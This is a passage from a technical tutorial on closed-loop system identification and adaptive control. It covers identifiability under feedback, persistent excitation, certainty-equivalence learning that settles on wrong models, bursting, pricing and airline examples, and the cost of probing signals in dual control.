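Subtracting the first from the second gives 0.4 b = 0.2, so b = 0.5 and a = 0.9. Pelckmans analyzes the same first-order system in general form and finds a unique solution exactly when the two gains differ. The precision depends on how much they differ. With 5,000 steps at each gain, the standard error of b is about 0.04. If the gains were 1 and 0.95, it would be about 0.36, and the estimate would be nearly useless even though the system is identifiable.

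A single policy can be enough if it has memory. Under u(t) = −y(t) − 0.2 y(t−1) the closed loop becomes

y(t+1) = 0.4 y(t) − 0.1 y(t−1) + e(t).

A model with coefficients a and b predicts (a − b) y(t) − 0.2 b y(t−1). The fitted coefficient on y(t−1) gives b = 0.5, and the one on y(t) then gives a = 0.9. After 10,000 steps the standard error of b is about 0.05, the same as with a probing signal of variance 0.04. This solution depends on the assumption that y(t−1) has no effect of its own on y(t+1).

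A nonlinear policy can also let the data determine the system. Suppose the motor saturates, so that u(t) = −y(t) for small deviations but the action never exceeds 1 in size. For deviations beyond 1, the action is constant and the next state rises by 0.9 for each unit of the current one. For smaller deviations, it rises by 0.4. Saturation thus gives the policy a second gain, equal to zero, which helps the direct method even though saturation is a hazard for the indirect one.

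This works only because the model is linear. A neural network could fit the same log perfectly while ignoring the action, by predicting the next state from the current one with a slope of 0.4 near zero and 0.9 further out. Alternating between two gains would rule that model out, since the same state would then occur with two different actions, but the data still wouldn't constrain the network's predictions for a third action. A probing signal that varies continuously covers a range of actions in every state the system visits.

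In the linear model, with a probing signal of variance s, the estimate of b has a standard error of 1/√(N s) after N steps. At s = 1, this error is much smaller than the error with a second gain or a policy with memory.

Prior knowledge can replace an experiment. If an engineer already knows that 0.9 of a deviation remains when the motor is off, then 0.9 − b = 0.4 and b = 0.5. Any error in the assumed figure produces an equal error in b, so an engineer who believed the figure was 0.95 would conclude that b is 0.55.

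### How many policies, and how complicated

Gustavsson and colleagues stated the general result for linear systems with n_u actions and n_y measured outcomes. The experimenter alternates between m linear policies and uses each for a fixed share of the time. Policy i computes u = F_i y + K_i v, where v is an external signal with n_v components. If the signal is varied enough and there is a delay somewhere in the loop, the direct method identifies the system exactly when

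rank [ K₁ … K_m  F₁ … F_m ;  0 … 0  I … I ] = n_u + n_y

at almost every frequency. The semicolon separates the upper rows of the matrix from the lower ones, and I is the identity matrix. The columns are the directions in which actions and outcomes vary, and together they must span every possible combination of the two. In the running example, the gain k = 1 contributes the column (−1, 1), which gives rank 1 when the rank should be 2. A second gain of 0.6 adds (−0.6, 1) and a probing signal adds (1, 0). Either one raises the rank to 2.

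Two rules follow. If every action has its own independent probing signal, the system is identifiable whatever the feedback. Without any probing signal, the matrix has m n_y columns and needs rank n_u + n_y, so the number of policies must satisfy

m ≥ 1 + n_u / n_y.

Determining the system for a robot with six motors and six measured joint angles requires data from at least two policies. A recommender that sets the exposure of ten topics and records a single outcome, such as time spent, requires at least eleven. How the policies differ also matters. For the robot, the matrix F₁ − F₂ must be invertible at almost every frequency, so changing the gain of only one motor isn't enough.

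The survey gives a practical reason to alternate between policies instead of adding a probing signal. When the outcome must stay within narrow limits, only a very good regulator can keep it there while a probing signal is added. It may be easier to find several adequate regulators than one close to the optimum.

For a single fixed linear policy with no noise of its own and no probing signal, Söderström, Gustavsson and Ljung (1975), in *Identifiability conditions for linear systems operating in closed loop*, derived a condition that is both necessary and sufficient. Suppose the next outcome depends on n_a recent outcomes and n_b recent actions, with d steps of delay beyond the usual one. Suppose also that the policy uses the current outcome, p earlier outcomes and q of its own earlier actions. The survey's version of the condition is then

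max(p + d − n_a, q − n_b) ≥ c,

where c is the number of factors that cancel between the closed loop's dynamics and the noise. It is usually zero.

The condition comes from counting equations. Substituting the policy into the system gives an equation with max(n_a + q, n_b + d + p) coefficients on its outcome terms. These have to determine n_a + n_b unknowns, and each cancellation removes one coefficient. In the running example with a plain gain, one coefficient has to determine two unknowns, so the left side of the condition is −1. Adding one earlier outcome to the policy raises it to 0, which is enough. An extra step of delay does the same, because under k = 1, y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) + 0.5 u(t−1) + e(t) becomes y(t+1) = 0.9 y(t) − 0.5 y(t−1) + e(t), and both coefficients can be read off directly. Ritschel's lecture course *Stochastic Adaptive Control* (Technical University of Denmark, 2023) gives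 an equivalent condition that counts the delay from the first step.

Very good policies do badly on this test. If the policy minimises the variance of the outcome, the condition requires d to be at least one more than the number of past noise terms in the system's equation. With the usual one-step delay, d is zero, so data from such a policy never identify the system. In the running example, the minimum-variance policy is k = 1.8, and we can learn only that a = 1.8b from its log. The best gain is also 1.8 for every model on that line with a nonzero b, which matters when an agent uses its model to choose the next policy.

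### When nobody knows the policy

Sometimes the policy is a person whose rule nobody has written down, and there is no measured probing signal. Anderson and Gevers (1982), in *Identifiability of Linear Stochastic Systems Operating Under Linear Feedback*, asked what a log from such a loop can determine, assuming that the operator follows a fixed linear rule and adds random variation to every action. They started from the joint spectrum of actions and outcomes, which summarises how strongly the two vary together at each frequency.

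If the operator's random variation is independent of the disturbance, and the analyst knows where the loop has a delay, this spectrum determines both the system and the operator's rule. The random variation then acts as a probing signal, and the analyst doesn't need a record of it.

The static loop of the previous section, y = b u + v and u = −k y + r, shows why the delay is necessary. If v and r are normally distributed white noise with mean zero, a log contains only three useful numbers: the variance of y, the variance of u and their covariance. Three numbers can't determine the four unknowns, which are b, k and the variances of v and r, so many combinations of system and policy fit the log. An economist has the same problem with only prices and quantities and no knowledge of how much the supply and demand curves each shifted. A delay adds information because the action can then affect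 only later outcomes.

Anderson and Gevers also allowed the operator's variations to depend to some extent on the disturbance. Under further technical conditions, the system remains identifiable, although the operator's rule may not be. Their set-up allows the operator to react to a gust of wind after it has moved the ship. The theorem does not cover an operator who sees the gust coming and steers against it before it hits, because the gust is then an unrecorded common cause of the action and the outcome.

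In most systems, an analyst can check from the spectrum whether the operator's variations are independent of the disturbance, provided that certain other conditions hold. The most important condition is a delay in both the system and the policy. Anderson and Gevers warned that the data can't confirm this delay, so the analyst has to know from physics, or from how the sensors work, that an action can't affect the measurement recorded at the same instant.

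### How much variety is enough

Engineers measure the variety in a signal by its order of *persistent excitation*. A signal is persistently exciting of order n if no fixed weighted sum of n consecutive values is always zero. A nonzero constant has only order 1, because the difference between two consecutive values is always zero. A sine wave has order 2, and white noise has every order.

A log can contain varied actions and still not determine the system. With k = 1 and no probing, the action in the running example is −y(t), which varies randomly and is persistently exciting of every order, yet a and b can't be determined separately from the log. Ritschel lists this among the pitfalls of closed-loop experiments. Data are *informative* for a model class if no two different models in the class make the same predictions on them. Whether data are informative depends on the system, the policy,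 any probing signal and the model class.

Gevers, Bazanella and colleagues (2009), in *Identification and the Information Matrix*, looked for the least excitation that is enough. To their surprise, the literature contained many sufficient conditions but no minimum. For a common family of linear models under feedback, they found that the probing signal only has to make up for what the policy lacks. With the usual one-step delay and no cancellations, its order must be at least

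min(n_a − p, n_b − q),

and almost any signal of that order will do. If this number is zero or negative, the loop's own noise is enough.

For the running example with a plain gain, the required order is 1, so a constant is sufficient. With u(t) = −y(t) + 1 the closed loop is

y(t+1) = 0.4 y(t) + 0.5 + e(t),

and the constant term reveals b. This assumes that the disturbance averages zero. If a steady load also pulled on the robot's joint, the constant term would be the sum of b and the load. Changing the target once, from 0 to 1, would solve this, because the load would stay the same and the constant term would rise by b.

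How varied the data must be depends on the model class, even for the same system. Gevers and colleagues simulated one system with 100,000 samples and a simple controller. A constant target was enough to identify a model of the right size. When they added one outcome term and one action term to the model, the same experiment was no longer informative, and they had to use a sine wave as the target instead.

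This affects the long regression, one of the remedies for bias. Enqvist's model, for example, uses 50 past outcomes and 100 past actions. Without probing, data from a fixed linear policy can identify a model like this only if the policy uses at least 50 earlier outcomes or 100 of its own earlier actions. A policy that is just a gain would need a probing signal of order 50, such as a sum of 25 sine waves. A more flexible model therefore reduces the risk of bias but requires more varied data.

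A system with several actions can be identified without any probing signal if the policy is sufficiently complicated and the engineer has picked one model class of fixed size, as engineers do in practice. Some engineers believed that each action needed its own probing signal, because a theorem from the 1970s requires this when the policy is fixed. *Closed-loop identification of MIMO systems* (Bazanella, Gevers and Mišković, 2009) traced this belief to a very demanding definition called "strong" identifiability. Under this definition, the estimate must converge to the true system for every model class that contains it, including classes of unlimited size.

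Bazanella and colleagues tested a case in between, with two actions, two outcomes and a probing signal on only one of the two targets. They designed the signal to keep the total variance of the parameter estimates, scaled by the number of samples, below 1. In 500 simulated experiments of 1,000 samples each, the scaled variance was 1.047. A factory could use this approach to vary its production rate without changing its target for product quality.

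Their argument is convincing for small linear models, where engineers often know roughly how many terms they need. It is weaker for a neural network that reads a long history, because such a network can represent so wide a range of systems that choosing it hardly limits the model class. For these networks, it is safer to follow the older, stricter requirement of a probing signal for every action.

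Delay and sampling rate matter in practice because most industrial controllers are simple. Shardt and Huang, in *Minimal Required Excitation for Closed-Loop Identification*, studied the standard kinds, which respond to the current error, its accumulated sum and sometimes its rate of change. For a first-order process, each additional sampling step of delay lowers the required order of the probing signal by one. Measuring more often divides a physical delay into more steps, so it can make routine data informative, but only if the process has a delay.

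Shardt and Huang simulated a heated tank with a delay of 30 seconds and a time constant of 200 seconds, repeating each 5,000-second run 100 times at several sampling intervals. When the target stayed constant, the estimates were accurate only at sampling intervals up to about 30 seconds. A single step in the target halfway through the run raised this limit to about 50 seconds and cut the standard deviation of the estimated time constant from about 90 seconds to 5.5. The true improvement was larger, because they discarded estimates above 400 seconds, which occurred only in the runs without the step.

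### Why the log cannot settle the question afterwards

The order condition contains n_a and n_b, the true numbers of outcome and action terms. For a fixed linear policy without noise or probing, an analyst who doesn't know these numbers cannot, in general, fit a model first and then check whether the system was identifiable. Gustavsson and colleagues showed this, and they credit the point to Torsten Bohlin among others.

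Their proof uses the same trick as before. The policy is an exact relation between actions and outcomes, so any multiple of it can be added to the system's equation without changing the data. For the policy with memory, the relation is u(t) + y(t) + 0.2 y(t−1) = 0. Subtracting half of it from the true system gives

y(t+1) = 0.4 y(t) − 0.1 y(t−1) + e(t).

This alternative system produces the same log, even though the action has no effect in it. The earlier calculation found b = 0.5 only because it assumed that y(t−1) had no effect of its own.

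Now suppose the alternative is the real system. An analyst who fits the first-order model to 10,000 steps will get a = 0.9 and b = 0.5, with a standard error of about 0.05 for b. The estimate is unique and looks precise, but the action actually has no effect. The usual checks won't reveal the mistake. Ritschel's course recommends testing whether the prediction errors are white and unrelated to current and past actions, preferably on a second data set. This model passes both tests because its prediction errors are exactly the disturbances e(t).

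If the model class is too large for the data, the matrix in the least-squares formula becomes singular or nearly so, and software can warn the analyst. This happens, for example, when the first-order model is fitted to data from a plain gain. The software gives no warning when the class is small enough to give a unique answer but doesn't contain the true system.

Validation on held-out data has the same limit if the data come from the same policy. Under k = 1, the three models in the table at the start of this section make identical predictions, so each has a mean squared error of 1 on any test set, however large. Running them freely for many steps with the same policy in the loop doesn't distinguish them either. In the robot tests by Boroujeni and colleagues, which showed a milder version of this, two models looked almost equally good until the controller was removed.

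A test set from another policy can distinguish the true model from the wrong ones. At k = 0.6, the true model still has a mean squared error of 1, while both wrong models have about 1.06. After 1,000 steps, that gap is about four times its standard error. With the controller off, the wrong models' error rises to about 2.3. In the case where the action does nothing, switching off the policy with memory would raise the fitted model's error from 1 to about 1.35. Testing on the held-out last tenth of a log made under one fixed policy would reveal none of these differences.

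## What happens when the model chooses the next policy

An agent usually fits a model to its log, runs the policy that would be best if the model were true, and then refits the model to the longer log. Acting as if the current estimate were exactly true is called *certainty equivalence*. Keskin and Zeevi (2017), in *On Incomplete Learning and Certainty-Equivalence Control*, describe it as passive learning because the agent never chooses an action in order to learn. The alternative is *dual control*, in which the agent chooses actions partly to learn from their results. According to *Self tuning regulators* (1975), dual control had given useful insight but had not reached implementation.

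Passive learning can still work, because every change of policy provides information about b, the action's effect. But data from two nearly equal gains provide little, so the agent learns less about b as its policy settles. Once the policy has nearly stopped changing, most of what the agent knows about b comes from its early data.

### When a wrong model gives the right policy

Suppose the agent only wants to minimise the variance of y. The best gain for a model (a, b) is then a/b, which makes the predicted next state zero. The best gain for the true system is 1.8.

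Suppose an engineer wrongly fixes b at 1 and lets the agent fit only a, each time to its newest data. With k = 0, the state carries over by a factor of 0.9, so the agent estimates a = 0.9 and sets the gain to 0.9. The model predicts that the factor will now be zero, but it is actually 0.45. Since b is fixed, the agent can match the new data only by raising a to 0.45 + 0.9 = 1.35. The next gain is 1.35, then 1.575, and the distance to 1.8 halves with every refit. The model converges to (1.8, 1.0), and its policy is optimal even though both coefficients are twice their true values.

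This happens because the loop stops changing only when the model's prediction matches the data. The model always predicts a closed-loop factor of zero, and the real factor, 0.9 − 0.5k, is zero only at k = 1.8. A model with a different ratio, such as (1.45, 1.05), would give k = 1.38 and an observed factor of 0.21, and the mismatch would change the estimate.

The engineer's guess at the effect, β, affects whether the gain converges to 1.8. Each refit multiplies the gain's distance from 1.8 by 1 − 0.5/β. Too large a β only slows convergence, but any β below 0.25 makes the gain swing further from 1.8 each time.

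Åström and Wittenmark (1973), in *On Self-Tuning Regulators*, proved a general version of this result for a regulator that combines least squares with minimum-variance control. If the estimates converge, the resulting policy is the minimum-variance policy an engineer would compute from the true parameters. They found this somewhat surprising because the least-squares estimate is biased.

The running example shows how the bias can be harmless. If the disturbance is e(t) + 0.5 e(t−1) instead of e(t), half of each shock returns one step later, and the best gain is 2.8 because the policy should also cancel that returning half. An agent that treats this disturbance as white noise, with b correctly fixed at 0.5, settles on an estimate of a = 1.4, although the true value is 0.9. The estimate is wrong, but the agent still chooses the best gain, since 1.4/0.5 = 2.8.

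Åström and Wittenmark assumed that the estimates converge. Praly, Lin and Kumar (1989) report that Becker, Kumar and Wei proved convergence for one such regulator in 1985, and that the limit is a random multiple of the true parameters. In the running example, the agent could end up at (1.8, 1.0) in one run and at (0.45, 0.25) in another. Regulation uses only the ratio of the two estimates, so the multiple doesn't affect it.

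The model's error would matter if the target changed. An agent with the model (1.8, 1.0) that wanted to hold y at 10 would choose u = 10 − 1.8y, and y would average only 5. This gap is easy to detect, so refitting would correct the model. Kumar and Praly (1987) point out that with coloured noise, an agent following a general target must also identify the noise coefficients.

Minimum-variance control also requires a system whose output can be held steady while the actions stay bounded. Prandini, in *A self-optimizing switching control scheme for uncertain ARMAX systems*, calls this assumption restrictive and often unrealistic.

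### When nothing corrects the wrong model

Most agents have to pay for their actions, in fuel, wear or money. Let the cost per step be y² + u². To find the best policy for a model (a, b), write the lowest cost still to come from state y as p y², leaving out the noise, whose contribution doesn't depend on y. The agent then chooses u to minimise

y² + u² + p (a y + b u)².

Setting the derivative with respect to u to zero gives u = −k y with

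k = a b p / (1 + b² p).

Putting this u back into the expression, which must equal p y², gives the scalar *Riccati equation*

p = 1 + a² p / (1 + b² p).

When the noise has variance 1, p is also the average cost per step. *Adaptive Linear Quadratic Gaussian Control* (Campi and Kumar, 1998) gives the same equations in matrix form.

For the true system, the Riccati equation becomes 0.25p² − 0.06p − 1 = 0. Its positive root is p = 2.12, and the best gain is 0.624. For the false model (1.45, 1.05), it becomes 1.1025p² − 2.205p − 1 = 0, with p = 2.38 and a gain of exactly 1. With this gain, the false model predicts a closed-loop factor of 1.45 − 1.05 = 0.4, and the real factor is also 0.9 − 0.5 = 0.4, so the agent observes what it expected. The real cost of 2.38 per step also matches the prediction, but it is 12% above the optimum.

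Of all the models that fit the log under one fixed gain, only one also has that gain as its best policy, and there the loop can rest. Solving the equations backwards for a given gain k, with f = 0.9 − 0.5k, gives

b = k (1 − f²) / (f (1 + k²)), a = f + b k.

Every gain that keeps the loop stable, apart from 1.8, has such a model. Some of them are:

| Gain k | Model (a, b) | Closed-loop factor, predicted and observed | Cost per step |
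|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | (0.90, 0) | 0.90 | 5.26 |
| 0.3 | (0.80, 0.16) | 0.75 | 2.49 |
| 0.624 | (0.90, 0.50), the true system | 0.59 | 2.12 |
| 1 | (1.45, 1.05) | 0.40 | 2.38 |
| 1.5 | (4.66, 3.01) | 0.15 | 3.32 |

In the top row, the model predicts that actions have no effect, so the agent doesn't act, and the log contains no evidence against that prediction.

Refitting can lead an agent past a good policy to a worse one. Suppose the engineer fixes b at 1.05 and the agent again fits only a to its newest data. Starting from k = 0, successive refits give gains of 0.53, 0.76 and 0.88, approaching 1. The cost drops from 5.26 to 2.15 after one refit, about 1% above the optimum, and then rises toward 2.38.

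In *Tuning of Gaussian Stochastic Control Systems*, Van Schuppen (1994) distinguishes three systems. The *ideal* system is the true system under its best policy, here k = 0.624. The *real* system is the true system under the policy derived from the model, and the *imaginary* system is the model under that same policy. An agent can stop learning once the real and imaginary systems produce statistically identical outputs. Van Schuppen asked when this agreement guarantees that the real system performs as well as the ideal one. It does for minimum-variance control and for *pole placement*, where the goal is a chosen closed-loop factor. For instance, if the goal is a factor of 0.5, agreement means that the real factor is also 0.5.

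With a quadratic cost on states and actions, the guarantee holds "only in exceptional circumstances". For a system with n state variables and one action, the models on which learning can settle form an n-dimensional set. Only a single model in that set, or a negligible part of it, gives the right policy. In the running example, n = 1, so the set is a curve, and the true system is the only model on it that gives the best policy.

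Van Schuppen conjectured that the guarantee holds exactly when the output alone determines the value of the objective. This fits the example. An agent that wants minimum variance can check whether y has become white noise. An agent whose objective penalizes its actions can measure that its loss is 2.38 per step, but it cannot tell from its log that 2.12 is possible.

Campi and Kumar observe that at a resting point the model's predicted cost equals the real cost, which can't be lower than the true optimum. A false model that persists is therefore too pessimistic about what the best policy could achieve, unless its own policy happens to be optimal. Some estimators deliberately favour optimistic models for this reason.

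Kumar (1984), in *Will self-tuning occur for general cost criteria?*, analysed differential equations that describe how the estimates move on average, and concluded that self-tuning will not generally occur once the cost includes the variance of the action. Lin, Kumar and Seidman published the fuller analysis in 1985. Kumar expected an exception for systems with a long enough delay, which is plausible because, with a delay, the log can be enough to identify the system even under a fixed policy.

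### Getting stuck for good

An agent that fits both coefficients to its whole log is harder to mislead, because large early changes in gain would let it identify the true values. It can still get stuck if it has only a few candidate models.

Suppose the agent considers only the true system and (1.45, 1.05), and always uses whichever has the higher likelihood. Early data make the true system twice as likely, so the agent starts with k = 0.624. At this gain the true system predicts a factor of 0.59 and the false model predicts 0.79, so evidence for the true system slowly accumulates. But a run of unlucky disturbances may put the false model ahead. The agent then switches to k = 1, where both models predict 0.4, so the likelihood ratio never changes again. The probability that this ever happens is at most one half, by a standard bound on likelihood ratios, and a rough calculation gives about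 0.4.

In *Adaptive control of Markov chains, I*, Borkar and Varaiya (1979) studied systems that move at random between states, with a finite set of candidate models and a fixed policy for each. They proved that the maximum-likelihood estimate converges to a model whose transition probabilities match the true system's under that model's policy. Both candidates in the example meet this condition. Campi and Kumar cite a later proof that least squares can also converge, with positive probability, to a false model from a finite set, resulting in permanently worse performance.

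Agents without a world model can have a similar problem. Q-learning estimates the long-run value of each action in each state, and the agent usually takes the action with the highest estimate. *Optimistic Training and Convergence of Q-Learning* (2026) gives an example in which the learner can represent the true values, but the equation that its estimates must satisfy has two solutions under this policy.

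### How fast information has to arrive

Persistent excitation requires information about every unknown to grow in proportion to the length of the log. Lai and Wei (1982), in *Least Squares Estimates in Stochastic Regression Models*, showed that much slower growth is enough. Their conditions concern the matrix

R = Σ φ(t) φ(t)ᵀ, with φ(t) = (y(t), u(t)) in the running example.

Its smallest eigenvalue, λ_min, measures the information about the combination of coefficients that the data determine least well, and λ_max measures the information about the best-determined one. If past data can't predict the noise, and the noise satisfies a mild bound on its size, least squares is consistent when

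λ_min → ∞ and (log λ_max) / λ_min → 0.

The squared error is then at most on the order of (log λ_max)/λ_min. λ_max is usually roughly proportional to N, the length of the data log, so the error shrinks to zero if λ_min grows faster than log N.

A probing signal that fades over time shows the difference. The table assumes a fixed gain in the running example.

| Variance of the probing signal at step t | Standard error of b after 10,000 steps | After 1,000,000 steps | Persistent excitation | Lai and Wei's conditions |
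|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.01 | 0.001 | Yes | Met |
| 1/√t | 0.07 | 0.02 | No | Met |
| 1/t | 0.32 | 0.26 | No | Not met |

Hu and Ljung, in *New Convergence Results for the Least Squares Identification Algorithm*, recall that researchers in the 1970s generally believed λ_min → ∞ would suffice for consistency. Ljung had proved this in 1976 for a finite collection of models, and several people tried to extend the proof to continuous ranges. Lai and Wei showed that the logarithmic condition can't simply be dropped. But it isn't always necessary, since Christopeit and Massmann (2013), in *A Note on an Estimation Problem in Models with Adaptive Learning*, give a regression that violates it and is still consistent.

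A certainty-equivalence loop is close to this borderline. Near the false model (1.45, 1.05), random errors in the estimated closed-loop factor keep moving the gain by about 0.75/√t, which acts much like a probing signal whose variance fades like 1/t. Campi and Kumar's analysis implies that, for all but a negligible set of systems, least-squares errors persist only in directions where the total information stays finite. An agent that refits both coefficients after every step might therefore leave the false model eventually. In practice it is stuck, because a tenfold increase in data adds only about as much information on b as one or two steps with a probing signal of variance 1, and getting the standard error down to 0.1 would take more than 60 tenfold increases.

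Weak information also makes unmodelled disturbances more dangerous. Hu and Ljung extended the error bound to disturbances of any form and found that the sum of their squares must grow more slowly than λ_min for the guarantee to hold. For a constant unmodelled push of 0.1, that sum reaches 10,000 after a million steps. By then, the probing signal with variance 1/√t has supplied only about 2,000 units of information, so the guarantee no longer applies.

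### Drift and bursting

Many agents discard old data to track a changing system. If the policy has settled, the remaining data may all come from one gain, and the estimate can drift along the line of models that fit them.

Suppose the agent wants minimum variance and keeps only the last 400 steps. At k = 1.8, its estimate can drift along the line a = 1.8b with no visible effect on performance. But if the estimate reaches (0.036, 0.02), an ordinary sampling error of 0.05 in a changes the gain from 1.8 to 4.3. The closed-loop factor becomes −1.25, so deviations flip sign and grow by a quarter at each step. The large deviations and changing gain provide plenty of information, which improves the estimate, and the loop settles. After another 400 steps, the agent has discarded the data that corrected the estimate.

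Engineers call these episodes *bursting*. Anderson's *Adaptive systems, lack of persistency of excitation and bursting phenomena* (1985) examined several widely used estimation algorithms, showed that the system's variables can burst and then subside, and suggested ways to avoid this. According to Espana and Praly's (1993) summary of the explanation, bursts in a loop with random disturbances occur because the target signals are not persistently exciting.

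Small lags in the real system that the model leaves out can also start a slow drift. Kokotovic, Riedle and Praly (1985) describe the resulting instability as a new phenomenon that doesn't occur in feedback systems with fixed parameters. A fixed controller with k = 1.8 would have stayed stable throughout the episode above.

A better estimator may not prevent bursts. *Bursting scenaria in adaptive algorithms* (1997) constructs a burst for a wide class of estimation algorithms without sufficient excitation, and derives a lower bound on how badly they can perform under perturbations. Continued excitation removes the cause of the bursts. If the system doesn't change, keeping the data from the first burst also helps, because those data rule out most of the line along which the estimate drifted.

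### Prices that settle too early

Sellers run the same kind of loop when they estimate demand, set the best price for that estimate and then observe sales. For example, a shop might know that it sells 100 units a week at a price of 10, but not how many sales, θ, it loses for each increase of 1 in the price. Weekly demand at price p is 100 − θ(p − 10) plus noise, and the price that maximises revenue is 5 + 50/θ.

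If the true θ is 5, the best price is 15, which brings in 1,125 a week. But if the estimate reaches 10, the shop charges 10, and average demand at that price is 100 whatever θ is. The shop then earns 1,000 a week and learns nothing more about θ. When the estimate is close to 10, the price changes very little, so each week's sales give little information about θ, and the estimate may stop changing before it moves away from 10.

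Keskin and Zeevi proved that, in a model with one unknown sensitivity, certainty-equivalence estimates can converge with positive probability to an uninformative point like this one. They call this *incomplete learning*. T. W. Anderson and John Taylor had concluded from simulations in 1976 that repeated least squares was consistent in a similar problem. Lai and Robbins disproved this in 1982 with a counterexample in which the action gets stuck at the edge of its permitted range. Den Boer and Zwart proved a similar result for pricing in 2014. Keskin and Zeevi showed that the problem doesn't depend on such limits, so removing a price cap would not solve it.

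Keskin and Zeevi found that incomplete learning can persist even when market changes keep the true sensitivity fluctuating. It disappears, in a suitable sense, if the sensitivity drifts away from the uninformative point faster than a critical rate. Small variations in the price itself are effective because they produce sales at prices where θ matters.

Their own remedy is to limit the estimator's memory to a window whose length adapts to the data. In both fixed and slowly changing markets, this avoids incomplete learning without deliberate experiments. In a fixed market, the estimates also become accurate. Limited memory contributed to bursting in the control example. One important difference is that the shop's demand depends only on the current price, so a bad estimate loses some revenue but can't start an instability. The shop also has only one unknown, whereas the control agent has two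 and can lose track of one combination of them.

Stopping early can be the right choice. Keskin and Zeevi cite Rothschild's 1974 analysis of a decision maker who values future rewards less than present ones. Even the optimal plan then has a positive probability of failing to identify the best option, because the experiments needed to find it would give up more reward than they would be expected to gain, after discounting.

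Airlines face a different problem, the *spiral-down effect*, which William Cooper, Tito Homem-de-Mello and Anton Kleywegt analysed in 2006. An airline protects some seats for passengers who pay the full fare, and it uses past full-fare sales to forecast how many to protect. It overlooks that some of these passengers buy a discount ticket when one is available. When the airline protects fewer seats, it sells more discount tickets and fewer full-fare ones, so its next forecast is lower still.

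In a simple example, a plane has 100 seats, demand for discount tickets is unlimited, and 40 passengers would pay the full fare if they had to. The share of these 40 who find a discount ticket equals the share of seats on sale at a discount. If the airline protects 40 seats for full-fare passengers, 24 of the 40 find discount tickets and 16 pay the full fare. The airline then protects only 16 seats, the number it sold at the full fare, and sells about 6 at that fare. Next it protects 6 and sells 2 or 3. With fares of 300 and 100, revenue falls from 10,800 towards 10,000, although selling no discount tickets would bring in 12,000.

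More experiments wouldn't help this airline as long as its model left out the effect of discount tickets on full-fare sales. The log already contains the data needed to estimate that effect, since full-fare sales were 40% of the protected seats on every flight. If the airline included the number of protected seats in its forecast, it would learn this relationship after a few flights.

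## Probing signals and what they cost

Probing keeps an agent from settling on a false model, but each probe briefly makes its actions worse. Alexander Feldbaum, a Soviet control theorist, called this trade-off *dual control* in 1960, because every action both steers the system and produces data about it. An agent has little reason to learn if it will soon stop, but if it will run for years, it has time to make up for an experiment that greatly hurts its performance in the first week.

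### Planning over beliefs

In principle, dynamic programming finds the best mix of steering and learning. It values an action by its immediate cost plus the lowest expected cost from the situation it leads to, and in dual control that situation includes what the agent knows. Suppose the agent in the running example starts with a normal distribution over the unknown coefficients a and b. Its belief stays normal after every observation, so two means, two variances and a covariance describe it completely. If z stands for these five numbers, the lowest cost still to come satisfies

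V(y, z) = min over u of { y² + u² + γ E[V(y′, z′)] },

where y′ and z′ are the next state and belief, and γ is a discount factor just below 1. The action u changes both y′ and z′. A certainty-equivalent agent ignores its effect on z′.

Wang, Li and Hjalmarsson (2026), in *Dynamic Programming for A Linear-Gaussian Dual Control Problem*, study a simpler system without memory. With one unknown, θ, the system is y = θu + e, where u is the agent's action and e is noise. If the noise has variance 1, the action reduces the variance of the agent's belief about θ from P to P/(1 + P u²). When P is 1, the agent learns nothing from u = 0, while u = 1 halves the variance and u = 2 cuts it to a fifth. The agent can calculate this reduction before it acts, so it can plan how much to learn, although it can't predict which way its estimate will move.

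The difficulty is the size of the calculation. In the running example, V depends on six numbers, and a grid with 100 values for each would have a trillion points. A robot with six motors and six joint angles has 72 unknown coefficients, whose covariance matrix alone can contain 2,628 different numbers. According to *Reinforcement Twinning with Twin-Guided Bayesian Policy Search and Replay-Driven Identification* (2026), exact dual control is tractable only for relatively small problems. *Model Predictive Control and Reinforcement Learning* (2024) quotes Feldbaum's 1963 conclusion that approximate solution methods were the most important problem for the immediate future.

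Even the theory of the exact solution is incomplete. Kiefer and Nyarko worked it out for the memoryless system in the 1980s, but only for bounded actions and costs. Wang and colleagues allow unbounded actions and quadratic costs, but replace the normally distributed surprise in each observation with a discrete one that has the same mean and variance. They prove that standard algorithms converge to the optimum of this modified problem, but they do not establish how close the resulting policy is to the original optimum.

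### The price of a probe

In the running example, it is easy to calculate what a probe costs. Let the cost per step again be y² + u², and let the agent use the best gain, so that u(t) = −0.624 y(t) + r(t). If r is white noise with variance s, the variance of the state is (1 + 0.25 s)/0.654, and the average cost per step is

(1 + 0.624²) × (1 + 0.25 s)/0.654 + s = 2.12 + 1.53 s.

Of the 1.53, the probe's own contribution to u² accounts for 1, and the extra deviations it causes account for 0.53.

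*Polylogarithmic Regret via Certainty Equivalence in Degenerate LQR* (Vignola, Zeilinger and Lee, 2026) gives an identity that extends this cost to any departure from the best policy. If the agent's action differs from −0.624 y by an amount d, this adds 1.53 d² to the expected total cost, whether d is random or planned. For example, if an agent alternated between gains slightly above and slightly below 0.624 instead of adding noise, getting the same amount of information about b would add almost exactly the same cost.

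The variance of the estimate of b is about 1/(N s) after N steps. A standard error of 0.05 therefore requires N s = 400, which takes 4,000 steps at s = 0.1 or 40,000 at s = 0.01. The total extra cost is 1.53 × 400, or about 612, in both cases. It can't be lower, because the information about b is at most the sum of the squared departures, and each unit of that sum adds 1.53 to the cost.

Slower probing makes the agent act on a poor model for longer. An agent that uses the false model (1.45, 1.05) sets its gain to 1 and loses an extra 0.26 per step. If it corrects its policy only at the end of the experiment, the extra loss is about 1,030 over 4,000 steps and 10,300 over 40,000. This loss favors strong, brief probing, but in practice motors have limited power, users notice strange recommendations, and a linear equation describes most systems only near their usual state.

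Whether a probing loss of 612 is worthwhile depends on how long the agent will run. Suppose the agent knows the closed-loop factor but has an error of δ in b. Its gain is then wrong by about 0.82 δ, which adds a loss of about 1.56 δ² per step. With δ = 0.05, the added loss is about 0.004 per step and takes about 157,000 steps to reach 612. An agent that will run for only 1,000 steps should settle for a much rougher estimate.

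### The best experiment under a limit

If the outcome has to stay within limits, the best experiment can require feedback, so engineers may have reason to collect closed-loop data even when they could switch the controller off. Gustavsson and colleagues showed this in 1976 for first-order systems like the running example. They maximized the determinant of the information matrix, a measure of how precisely the data determine a and b together, while keeping the variance of the outcome below a fixed limit.

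The next state is 0.9 y + 0.5 u + e. If s is the part of the action's variance that the current state doesn't explain, the variance of the state is at least 1 + 0.25 s. It equals this minimum only when k = 1.8, where feedback cancels the 0.9 y term. The minimum-variance policy therefore allows the most probing (the largest s) for a given state variance.

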